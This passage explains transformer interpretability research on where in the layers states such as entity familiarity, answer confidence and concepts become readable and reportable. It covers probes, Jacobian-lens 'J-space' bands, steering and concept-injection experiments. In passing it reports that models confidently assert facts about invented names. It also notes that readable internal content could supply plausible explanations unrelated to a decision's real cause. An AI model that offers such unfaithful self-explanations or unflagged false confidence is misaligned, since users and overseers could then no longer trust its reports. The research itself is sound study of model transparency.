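This order favours self-report. If a state resembles a word's meaning in context, it can be present by the middle of the network, when half the layers remain and the next word has not been chosen.

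### When a model's own states become readable

A user who asks a model about itself wants to know something about the model rather than a fact about the text, such as the meaning of "bank." Researchers have identified fairly precisely the layers where two relevant internal states form: whether the model recognizes an entity and how confident it is in an answer.

A linear probe can identify which entity a name refers to in the early layers of Llama 2 7B, according to *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025). *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found that the features that best distinguish entities known to the model from unknown ones come later, in the middle layers.

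Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, followed this second signal through four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The prompts asked who or what something was, using the names of famous, obscure but real, and invented people and places. At the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe tried to separate the famous names from the invented ones. Its AUROC rose sharply between about 15 and 30 percent of the way through the layers and then stayed near its maximum, although the single best layer came much later.

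| Bielik model | Total layers | Layer at 30% of depth | Best probe layer | Layers left above each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 22 or 12 |
| 4.5B | 60 | 18 | 36 | 42 or 24 |
| 7B | 40 | 12 | 27 | 28 or 13 |
| 11B | 50 | 15 | 31 | 35 or 19 |

By either count, the models had many layers left in which they could have detected that a name was unfamiliar, but their answers almost never indicated it. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals, one was hedged and the rest were plain assertions, even though two thirds of the names were obscure or invented. Too little depth probably does not explain this. Either the later layers could not use the signal that a name was unfamiliar, or training had never taught the models to act on it.

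A second study, Brzezinka (2026), *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, used Google's Gemma-4-12B, which sometimes declines to answer. Moving the model's residual stream at layer 30 towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24 to 100 percent. Moving it towards "familiar" cut refusals about unknown ones from 73 percent to zero. This shows that later layers in this model can turn such a signal into a different answer, although a refusal is not quite a report of unfamiliarity.

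Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied confidence with both probes and interventions in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They showed the 62-layer model Gemma 3 27B a question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to rate how likely the answer was to be correct. To steer the model, they took the average residual stream from its most confident trials, subtracted the average from its least confident trials, and added the difference, or its negative, at a chosen layer and position.

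Steering worked at the line break right after the answer, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. That token comes before the request for a rating, so the model had already evaluated the answer by then. At the last token before the rating, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35, which leaves at least 26 layers above. The confidence signal therefore reaches the position where the model must report it at a depth a little past the midpoint of the network.

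It is less clear what this signal measures. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, trained two probes at the position after the answer in Gemma 4 31B. One predicted whether the answer was correct, and its AUROC levelled off at about 0.66 by layer 30. The other predicted whether the model would later stand by the answer or withdraw it, and reached about 0.94 at layer 38. In Gemma 3 27B the second signal peaked at layer 32. When a user asks "Are you sure?", the model's reply may accurately reflect how ready it is to stand by its answer, but be a poorer guide to whether the answer is right.

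### Why a probe's best layer is only a rough date

The main difficulty is deciding where to start counting the layers left for a report. In the 60-layer Bielik model, starting from the best probe layer leaves 24 layers, while starting from the end of the steep rise in probe accuracy leaves 42. The best layer is where a probe reads the state most accurately, but the state may have formed much earlier. If accuracy stays nearly flat over dozens of layers, small chance differences determine which layer scores highest.

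*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether an answer is a hallucination, meaning a fluent falsehood. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's best layer was 14, 15 or 17 on three sets of ordinary-language questions, but 28 on a synthetic set. Several late layers reached a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on the synthetic set, so the choice between them was arbitrary and doesn't show that the model took longer to process those questions.

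Taking the first layer at which a probe succeeds avoids this problem but can place the state too early, because the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies it. Brzezinka checked for this by comparing obscure real athletes with invented ones. The models should contain almost no information about either group, but a probe could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. Part of the signal must therefore come from the names themselves, perhaps because invented ones look slightly odd. Famous and obscure real names were also easy to separate, so familiarity was clearly present too, but an early rise in the curve could reflect both familiarity and the form of the names.

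An estimate of the layer where a state forms can also be too late. Simple probes find only information that a weighted sum of the vector's entries can pick out, and the network might hold the state in a more complicated form several layers earlier. The estimate also depends on which token is tested. In the confidence experiments, steering worked about ten layers earlier at the line break than at the last token of the prompt, so testing only the last token would have given too late a layer.

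The gap between decoding and use that appeared in the bracket networks also affects estimates of the layer at which a state forms. Kumaran and colleagues could decode confidence from the token just after the line break, but steering there had no effect. At the line break itself, steering worked best at layers 21 to 25, but the activations explained most about the model's stated confidence, beyond what its token probabilities explained, at around layer 40. By then the signal had probably already passed to later tokens, so changing it at the line break came too late to affect the rating. Counting the remaining layers from layer 40 would miss at least 15 layers in which the model could already use the state.

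## The later layers: how features become a next-token prediction

By the middle of the network, the residual stream contains features such as a word's meaning in context, but the unembedding can extract little from them. The later layers convert these features into scores for particular tokens. Lad and colleagues describe this conversion in their last two stages, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. Much of the evidence for these stages comes from individual MLP neurons.

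### Neurons that raise or lower particular tokens

A neuron is one entry of the expanded vector inside an MLP. When it is active, it adds a fixed vector w_out to the residual stream, multiplied by the strength of its activation. Leaving out the final normalisation, the neuron's direct effect on the token scores is

z = W_U w_out

which contains one number for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, sorted neurons by how these numbers are distributed. They used two statistics, where μ is the mean of the numbers in z and σ is their standard deviation:

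skew = mean of ((z − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = mean of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a bell curve zero. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) explains that high kurtosis means the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis. The skew is positive for prediction neurons, which raise the scores of those few tokens, and negative for suppression neurons, which lower them.

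Suppose a vocabulary has 100 tokens, including the years "1969" and "1970", and a prediction neuron adds 5 to the score of each year and 0 to everything else. The mean effect is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.7, so each year lies (5 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 7 standard deviations above the mean. The skew is about 6.9 and the excess kurtosis about 45. A suppression neuron that subtracts 5 from the same two scores has the same kurtosis but a skew of about −6.9.

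Suppose the text reads "The first moon landing took place in", and "1969" and "July" are tied as the only likely next tokens. If the prediction neuron is active at 0.4, it adds 2 points to "1969" and raises its probability from 50 to 88 percent. If the suppression neuron is also active, at 0.2, it subtracts 1 point, lowering the probability to 73 percent.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons of both types in GPT-2 Medium. One raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, and another lowers the scores of tokens containing an open parenthesis. They also found neurons that split the vocabulary in two, for instance by raising the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the scores of those that do not.

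Some neurons make years more likely as the next token, while others, called suppression neurons, make them less likely. The suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token really was one of those they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that they respond when a year is plausible but uncertain. The two kinds of neurons would then act as an ensemble, whose combined estimate is more reliable than any single neuron's.

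### Where these neurons are

Prediction neurons are rare in the first half of a network. Lad and colleagues found that they appear around the midpoint, become most common about 85 percent of the way through the layers and then decline. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier found prediction neurons followed by suppression neurons in five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting points, and in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports that both kinds also tend to be in the last layers of OLMo-7B, an open model with a different type of MLP.

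In the imagined 60-layer model, the peak would be at about layer 51, so a state that forms at layer 40 would appear when the network is already converting features into candidate words.

The intermediate prediction read with the logit lens starts to approach the final one over the same range of layers, as prediction neurons become more common. Phi-1, which has fewer prediction neurons than the other Phi models, approaches its final prediction more slowly. This is only a correlation across layers and models, and it does not hold near the final layers, where predictions keep converging after prediction neurons start to become less common.

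Even in these layers, most neurons belong to neither type. The Phi models have by far the highest densities, reaching nearly 15 percent prediction neurons and 25 percent suppression neurons in a layer. Densities in GPT-2 are five to eight times lower. The remaining neurons may affect the output indirectly or do something else, so the upper layers may still have capacity for other work.

### Voting on "-ing"

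Lad and colleagues tested the ensemble idea by asking whether the next token ends in "ing". They built a balanced set of examples, each with 24 tokens of context, and selected 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons for that ending in GPT-2 XL. They then trained probes to predict the answer from the activations of either one neuron or a group, taken just before the token appeared.

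Every group of neurons did better than any single neuron. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, some of which came close to the model's own accuracy. Groups of prediction neurons exceeded the model's accuracy, but this comparison favors the probes, because they only had to choose between two classes while the model had to rank its whole vocabulary.

Simple voting shows why a group can do better. If five voters are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. The gain is smaller for real neurons because they share inputs and therefore some of their mistakes. Every neuron adds to the same stream, and the unembedding sums their effects on each token, so the network needs no separate mechanism to count the votes. But the probe learned its own weights for the neurons, so the experiment establishes that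 their information is complementary, not how closely the network's own weighting resembles the probe's.

### Sharpening the distribution

Lad and colleagues measured the length of the vector each MLP adds to the residual stream in all 16 of their models, and found that it grew with depth and peaked near the end. In the last layers, the entropy of the logit-lens prediction also generally fell. They suggest that suppression neurons contribute by lowering the scores of unsuitable tokens and removing features that are no longer needed.

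To test whether later layers narrow the prediction, researchers ran a block of five consecutive layers twice. In a 24-layer model, for example, layers 16 to 20 would run, then run again on their own output before layer 21. When the repeated block was in the later half, the entropy of the final prediction fell. Repeating these layers thus amplified their normal effect of narrowing the distribution. Entropy only measures how concentrated a prediction is, though, so it can also fall when a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

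The last layers sometimes reduce the model's confidence. In some Pythia models, the entropy rises again just before the output, which may be a correction for overconfidence. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons can also correct overconfidence by reducing the model's confidence in its top token.

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium that can flatten the next-token distribution without favouring any token. Its output vector is long but almost perpendicular to the directions that the unembedding reads, so its direct effect z is close to zero. It acts through the final normalisation, which rescales the whole stream. When the neuron adds length in an unread direction, normalisation shrinks the rest of the stream, and all the token scores shrink together, much as they do at a higher sampling temperature. When the researchers forced the neuron to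 higher activations, entropy rose while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. A search for neurons with high kurtosis would have missed this neuron.

### Guess first, refine later

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) propose a different description, "Guess-then-Refine", in which the network has a candidate for the next token from the first layer and revises it through the remaining layers. They followed these candidates through GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction at each layer before the unembedding.

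The early candidates were mostly very common tokens. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia made up more than 75 percent of the top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. By the last layer, some 80 percent of those early predictions had changed. Predicting common tokens makes sense when a layer has little context to use, because a word such as "the" is then the most likely to be correct.

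When the right token was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top of the ranking around layer 5 on average in both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20.

Recalled facts showed a similar contrast within a single answer. Completing a prompt such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in" with "New York City" takes three forward passes. Among correct three-token answers in Pythia 6.9B, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The first token needs the most layers because it commits the model to an answer, and each later pass can read the tokens already written. When the models recalled a wrong fact, first tokens still generally needed more layers than later ones, but multi-token answers no longer took more layers than single-token ones.

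The difference between guessing and refining was clearest on multiple-choice questions. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four worked examples and then a question from MMLU, whose answers are A, B, C or D. The four letters rose to the top of the ranking within roughly the first half of the layers, but their order kept changing until late in the network. Sentiment questions, where the options were "positive" and "negative", showed the same pattern.

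An intervention confirmed the turning point without using a lens. The researchers took the residual-stream vector at the answer position from a sentiment question and inserted it into the same layer while the model was working on an MMLU question. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, so the remaining layers must have recovered the right set of options from the rest of the prompt. When they did it at a later layer, the model answered the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative", so by that depth the vector already determined which set of answers the model would choose from.

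### Do the early layers predict anything?

In both accounts, the later layers settle which token the model outputs, and individual tokens can follow different paths. They differ over the first half of the network, where Lad and colleagues see little progress towards a prediction and Gupta and colleagues see guesses from the start. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of lens. When Gupta and colleagues applied the logit lens to their own models, the early guesses at common words disappeared, and the top predictions were mostly rare tokens that made no sense.

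*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) compares the two kinds of lens in eight Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. It reports how often each lens ranked the model's final token first, and divides the layers into three phases by how the directions the learned lens reads change with depth.

| Phase | Average share of layers | Learned lens ranks the final token first | Logit lens ranks it first |
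|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | From about 20%, rising to 35% of positions | About 1% |
| Middle | 59% | Rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Late | 21% | Rises further | 30–50% |

Information about the next token is thus present long before the unembedding can read it. The late layers convert it into a readable form with additions to the residual stream up to ten times as large as earlier ones. This reconciles most of the evidence, because the learned lens can detect a prediction once the stream contains enough information to make it, while the logit lens detects it only after the late layers have made it readable.

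It remains doubtful whether these early predictions should be called guesses, because a learned lens is trained to reproduce the final output and may turn weak evidence into a prediction that no layer has made. Gupta and colleagues tested one version of this concern by training a lens with the word "the" weighted a thousand times less than usual. "The" was still among the most frequent early predictions, so its frequency in the lens's training probably isn't the whole explanation. But the network itself never uses that lens. The insertion experiment is stronger evidence because it changed what the model wrote, though it supports the claim that the model chooses a set of possible answers early more directly than the claim that it guesses "the" early.

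Lombardo and colleagues found that the late phase takes up nearly the same number of layers however deep the model is, and that the middle of the three phases absorbs most of the extra depth. Their evidence is correlational and covers only two model families. If the pattern holds more widely, deeper models have more layers in which to compare candidates before they start turning the selected one into output.

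Looped models run the same block of layers several times in one forward pass. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that ordinary models converted to this design repeat mainly their middle stages, while separate layers before and after the loop handle the beginning and the end. In Ouro, which was trained with loops from the start, attention in each loop resembled that of an entire Llama model. So, at least in looped models, the number of layers that have already run doesn't reliably indicate which stage the network has reached.

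### What happens to a state that the next word does not need

Training rewards a language model for predicting text, and the final vector at a position affects only the next token. Suppose a representation of the sea forms at layer 40 while the model is writing about tax. It does not help predict the next word, so there is no evident reason for later layers to preserve it. In some experiments, signals of an injected concept do fade in the last layers.

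Earlier layers can contain features that don't help predict the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identify two reasons. Later positions may use a feature through attention, so training on their predictions favors computing it in advance. The model also uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at one position can appear at others where it doesn't.

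They tested this on a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the state of squares that didn't affect the next legal move, but less accurately than the state of squares that did. The first of these reasons weakens towards the top of the network, because attention at later positions can read a feature only in layers above the one where it formed. If a feature first appears at layer 58 of 60, later tokens could use it in only two layers.

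A network may keep a state even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images of simple objects to three models that process both images and text, and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", which the models had to answer in one word. The researchers then used probes to try to recover details that the question had not asked about, including the number of other objects.

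In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best layer of the residual stream had an average error of 0.60 when counting the other objects, compared with 2.00 for the baseline. The last layer was usually about as informative as the best one. Using only the scores of "yes" and "no" gave an error of 1.78, so they contained almost nothing about the count. Using the scores of several hundred leading tokens reduced the error to 0.84. Most of the unrequested information had therefore reached the output scores, but in differences between tokens that the model was very unlikely to choose, so a user who reads only the answer would not see it.

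A question can change which information matters. The same study found that the top scores retained more information about properties named in the question than about those left out. If the user asks whether anything unrelated to tax is on the model's mind, the representation of the sea becomes relevant because it determines whether "yes" or "no" is correct. But the network must also have learned to connect the question to that representation. Ordinary training text contains questions about what people are thinking, and the correct answers never depend on the state of the model that reads them. Pretraining therefore does little to directly train the later layers to base the answer on that state, even when the question is about it.

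If the connection exists, the multiple-choice results suggest that, for a yes-or-no report, the model could already rank "yes" and "no" highest by the middle of the network, before the state forms at layer 40. The remaining layers would only have to detect the state and rank one answer above the other. Naming the sea should take more layers, because "sea" is a content word that the question does not supply. It resembles the first token of a recalled fact, which in Pythia 6.9B became the top-ranked token only when about five layers remained.

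The phases that Lombardo and colleagues describe give a rough idea of how many layers are left for self-report. If the late phase took up 21 percent of a 60-layer model, it would begin at about layer 48, leaving seven layers after layer 40 before the network starts to produce its output. There may be more, since the late phase is hardly longer in deeper models. Layers in that phase can still change the answer, but they contribute most strongly to the output and may amplify the lead of an answer that is already ahead.

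Such amplification could hide a weak report. Suppose "no" leads "yes" by 1 point at layer 55, so that "yes" has a probability of 27 percent. If the last five layers double both scores without adding evidence, the lead grows to 2 points and the probability of "yes" drops to 12 percent. The state would still have raised the score of "yes", but the model would report it less than half as often.

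## The band of layers whose contents can be put into words

The logit lens and the tuned lens both measure how close a layer is to predicting the next word. For self-report, it matters more whether a layer holds a state that the model could put into words if asked, even when that state is unrelated to the next word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a lens built to find such states and applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025. The paper concludes that only some layers hold these states and that, within those layers, only a small part of the residual stream drives what the model reports.

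### The Jacobian lens

Suppose an experimenter slightly changes one number in the residual stream at layer l. The later layers carry the change upwards, and the final vector shifts at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities. Each entry gives how much one number in the final vector changes for a small change in one number of the intermediate vector. The Jacobian lens uses the average of many such tables:

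J_l = E[∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t]

Here t is the position of the change, t' is the same position or a later one, and E stands for the average over positions and over 1,000 text excerpts of 128 tokens each. The lens multiplies an intermediate vector by this average table and then applies the network's usual last steps:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which J_l leaves the vector unchanged. Suppose a residual stream has only two entries, and the unembedding uses the first as the score of "sea" and the second as the score of "tax". A middle layer stores the idea of the sea as a 3 in the second entry, giving the vector (0, 3). Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "tax" a probability of 95 percent. If the later layers on average swap the two entries, J_l swaps them too. The Jacobian lens then turns the vector into (3, 0) and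 gives "sea" a probability of 95 percent.

The averaging is meant to separate what a state generally disposes the model to say from its effects in a single text. A representation of a spider might raise the score of "eight" in a question about legs and of "web" in a story about a barn. Averaging over many texts dilutes these local effects but preserves the tendency to make the model say "spider" at some point. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

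*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why an average of slopes can work as a readout. Part of the argument rests on a result called Stein's lemma. If x follows a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ, then

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)]

The left side is the average slope of g, and the right side is the slope of the best straight-line fit to it. If g(x) = x³ and x follows a standard bell curve, both are 3. But if x can only be 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3 while the best fit has slope 1. Real activations do not follow a bell curve exactly, so the Jacobian lens only approximates the best linear readout.

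Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a concept found in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. On all six, the Jacobian lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the logit lens and the tuned lens did. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the Hugging Face website, compares the Jacobian and logit lenses on a single prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", in Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and a spider as the leading concept from layer 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

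Each token in the vocabulary has a lens vector at each layer, the direction in the residual stream that raises that token's score in the lens. A model has more tokens than dimensions, so a large enough mixture of lens vectors could reproduce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as all weighted sums of a limited number of lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of a state is the closest such sum, and everything else is the remainder. In the layers they measured, the J-space part explained at most 10 percent of the variance in the residual stream beyond what random directions explained.

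### Three bands of depth

The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100 by percentage depth. They divided Sonnet 4.5 into a sensory band up to about layer 38, a workspace band from there to about layer 92, and a motor band above that. "Workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes information available for report and reasoning by broadcasting it to many specialised processes. The researchers take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

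Comparing the lens vectors of each pair of layers with the similarity measure CKA showed an early block covering about the first third of the network, a long middle block and a small late one. In some models the change between blocks was more gradual, and sampling only some of the layers makes it look sharper than it is. With 25 sampled layers, each boundary is also uncertain by about 4 percent of the network's depth, or two to three layers in a 60-layer model.

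The lens's readings change at roughly the same depths. In the first third of the layers, the excess kurtosis of its scores is near zero, meaning that no small group of tokens stands out. The kurtosis rises at the start of the workspace band and falls in the last few layers. The top-ranked token also starts to persist from one position to the next, as would be expected if it reflected a topic rather than a particular upcoming word, and this persistence fades near the end. In the early layers, the lens almost never ranks the model's actual next token highly. Its accuracy in predicting that token rises slowly through the middle layers and jumps in the final few, where it mostly reads the word the model is about to produce.

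All of these measures depend on the lens, so the early band could simply be the region where the lens fails. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that does not use it. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's starting vector with a mixture of two countries, A and B. With α as A's share of the mixture, they measured where the resulting activation h(α) lay on the line between the two pure cases:

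share = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers it followed the mixture roughly in proportion, so a mixture with 40 percent A would give about 0.4. From around layer 38 it stayed near 0 or 1, switching between them at a threshold. The pattern held across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. The network therefore settles on one country at about the depth where the lens starts to give readable results.

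This makes it unlikely that the lower boundary is purely an artefact of the lens. But the flip sharpened over many layers, with the range of mixtures that gave intermediate values shrinking steeply between layers 21 and 42. The test also shows only that the network commits to an interpretation there, so earlier layers may still hold something the model could report.

### How the bands fit the four stages

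Gurnee and colleagues did not map their bands onto the four stages that Lad and colleagues proposed, but a rough comparison is possible.

| Depth in Sonnet 4.5 | Band | What the Jacobian lens reads | Same depth in a 60-layer model | Stages that overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–38 | Sensory | Mostly noise | Layers 1–22 | Detokenization and most of feature building |
| 38–92 | Workspace | Concepts that persist across tokens | Layers 23–55 | The end of feature building and most of prediction ensembling |
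| 92–100 | Motor | The next token | Layers 56–60 | Residual sharpening |

The motor band matches the four-stage account best, since in both accounts the last few layers work on the output itself. The other boundaries do not match. The workspace band starts in the middle of the feature-building stage and contains the stage boundary at the network's midpoint, where prediction neurons begin to appear. Those neurons are most common at about 85 percent of depth, so a network may be raising the scores of particular tokens while it still holds concepts unrelated to the next word.

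The stages describe what layers do, while the bands describe the format of what layers hold, so these mismatches are not a contradiction. The measurements also come from different models, and the stage boundaries may be in different places in Sonnet 4.5.

The difference affects how many layers remain after a state forms. If a state forms at layer 40 of 60, the bands leave 15 workspace layers before the motor band begins. The phases that Lombardo and colleagues found in Qwen and OLMo models leave only about seven layers before the network starts to produce its output. Their late phase begins where the residual stream becomes much easier to read with the unembedding, whereas the motor band begins where the next token crowds out other concepts. The layers between these two points seem to serve as workspace while also starting to produce the output.

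Layers within the workspace band have different roles. In one experiment, a sentence implied a concept without naming it, for example France through croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. The model was then told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the lens vector for "France" from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from layers 38 to 54 barely affected naming, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Across 63 such items, the early workspace layers mattered for using the concept in ways other than saying it.

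Detecting a state resembles the avoidance task in that the right answer is something other than the concept's name, in this case "yes". A concept that enters the J-space late might therefore still appear as a word in the answer, but enter too late for the model to say correctly whether a state is present. Nobody has tested this, and avoiding a word is a different task from noticing a state.

### The part of a state that reaches a report

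To connect the J-space with self-report, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". This could mean that the answer depends on the J-space, or that both reflect a decision made elsewhere. The researchers therefore exchanged the concept for another one. If V is a matrix with the lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" as its columns, the swap is

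c = V⁺ h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the strengths of the two concepts in the state h, and σ exchanges them. If soccer had a strength of 4 and rugby 0.5, they would become 0.5 and 4, and the rest of the state would not change. The model now said that it had thought of rugby. Swaps in fourteen categories reliably moved the new item towards the top of the model's ranking.

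Lens vectors are expected to be related to the words a model produces, because the researchers found those vectors by their effect on words. A direction outside the J-space might encode the same concept and influence the model's report just as strongly. To test this, they needed a concept vector that did not come from the lens. They recorded the residual stream just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part, made of up to 16 lens vectors, and the remainder.

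The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance. Yet when the researchers repeated the naming experiment, it was far more effective:

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

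They scaled all of these changes to the same size, so the table compares the effects of equally large changes in each direction. In an ordinary forward pass, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the part with 6.5 percent of the vector's variance, because that part has about a quarter of the vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25) and the remainder has about 97 percent. The remainder could therefore still contribute something, even if a change of a given size in its direction has only a weak effect.

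In a further control, the researchers swapped the remainder again but held the concept's lens coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run, at every layer and position. The effect fell from 5 percent to zero. So the remainder had influenced the answer only when later layers derived the concept from it and wrote that concept into the J-space. Later layers can evidently convert a state into a form the model can report, but they rarely did so in this experiment.

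The same split gave a similar result with concept injection. The researchers told the model that someone might have placed a thought in its activations, added a vector while it processed the user's message, and checked how highly the model ranked the concept at the point in its reply where it names the thought. Injecting the J-space part led the model to name the concept nearly as often as injecting the full lens vector. Injecting the remainder rarely did so, even at several times the strength. This test measures whether the model can identify an injected concept, and does not show that it can tell an injection from its absence.

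These tests are somewhat circular. The J-space part contains the directions that on average make the model say the concept's name, so removing it also removes the most obvious route to a report. However, the experiments also showed that no other route replaced it, even when the prompt explicitly asked about a thought. The J-space part also accounted for most of the effect in tasks that do not involve saying the concept, such as two-hop questions with an unspoken intermediate step.

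### Using information without reporting it

Much of what a model does with information bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, they set four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. Each time, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed the question.

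The model then identified the passage as French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Only naming the language and reasoning about it depended on the J-space. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks, so its appearance does not show that the model was using it.

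Line length was a more extreme case. The researchers showed the model eleven passages with line breaks at a regular width. The model continued them with line breaks in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not change where the line ended. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, number tokens appeared in the lens at twenty positions of one passage, and the model answered "46". The same swap changed that answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

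In both tasks, the model already uses the relevant information correctly. In the language task, the information is also in the J-space, but the model doesn't need it there to continue the text. In the line-length task, it enters the J-space only when a question requires it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, attributes the automatic processing to practice, because the model has continued enormous amounts of text. If a model hasn't had comparable practice at self-report, it may depend on the J-space more for self-report than for most other answers.

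A probe does not show which of these formats it is reading. In another experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly changed. Conversely, sentences in the past tense raised the corresponding probe by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed low in the lens's ranking. To a researcher who had only the probe, the tense would look fully available to the model.

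Standard benchmarks are also a poor guide to whether a layer is dispensable. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Scores on MMLU, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text stayed near their original level, but the model's summaries and sonnets became worse than those of Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5. Layers can thus lose much of their reportable content with little effect on the multiple-choice tests that researchers often use to make this judgment.

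### Enough layers but the wrong format

Given these results, the layers left for a report should be counted from where a state enters the J-space, rather than from where it first forms. Suppose that a representation of the sea forms at layer 40 of 60, but outside the J-space. A probe could detect it there, with 20 layers remaining. Before the model could report it, one of those layers would have to convert it into the reportable format, and later ones would have to use the result. If the conversion happened at layer 50, only 10 of the 20 layers would be left for the report. If it never happened, the representation could still influence the text in other ways, but the model could not report it.

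*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example, from the open model Llama 3.1 8B, of an internal state that determined a decision but was in the wrong format to be put into words. Exchanging the whole state at layers 19 to 30 cut the model's acceptance rate to zero, and so did exchanging only the part outside the J-space. Exchanging only the J-space part left the rate at 45 to 47 percent. At the relevant position, the lens showed words such as "but" and "incorrectly", which look like commentary on the decision but did not determine it. If someone asked the model to explain its decision, this readable content could supply a plausible answer that had little to do with the cause.

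The clean division depends partly on the method. When the same researchers split the state with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns its own dictionary of features, both parts had substantial influence.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found a related separation without using the Jacobian lens. It trained one set of probes to detect whether a model's internal state distinguishes solvable from unsolvable maths problems, and another to detect whether the model will say so. Both performed well above chance, but they relied on different directions in the residual stream. This fits the idea of separate formats, though probes alone are weaker evidence than a swap.

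This may not explain every missing report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a direction associated with pain into language models, which did not report it. A probe could still detect the injected state in the last layer, at the position where the model produced its report. Training a small set of additional weights, with no clue in the text, enabled the model to report the state without error, so the necessary information had been present but the network had not used it.

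One possible reason is the wrong format. Another is that an earlier step failed, so the representation needed for a report never formed. Training did not produce a general ability to put internal states into words, since what the model learned extended little beyond the directions used in training.

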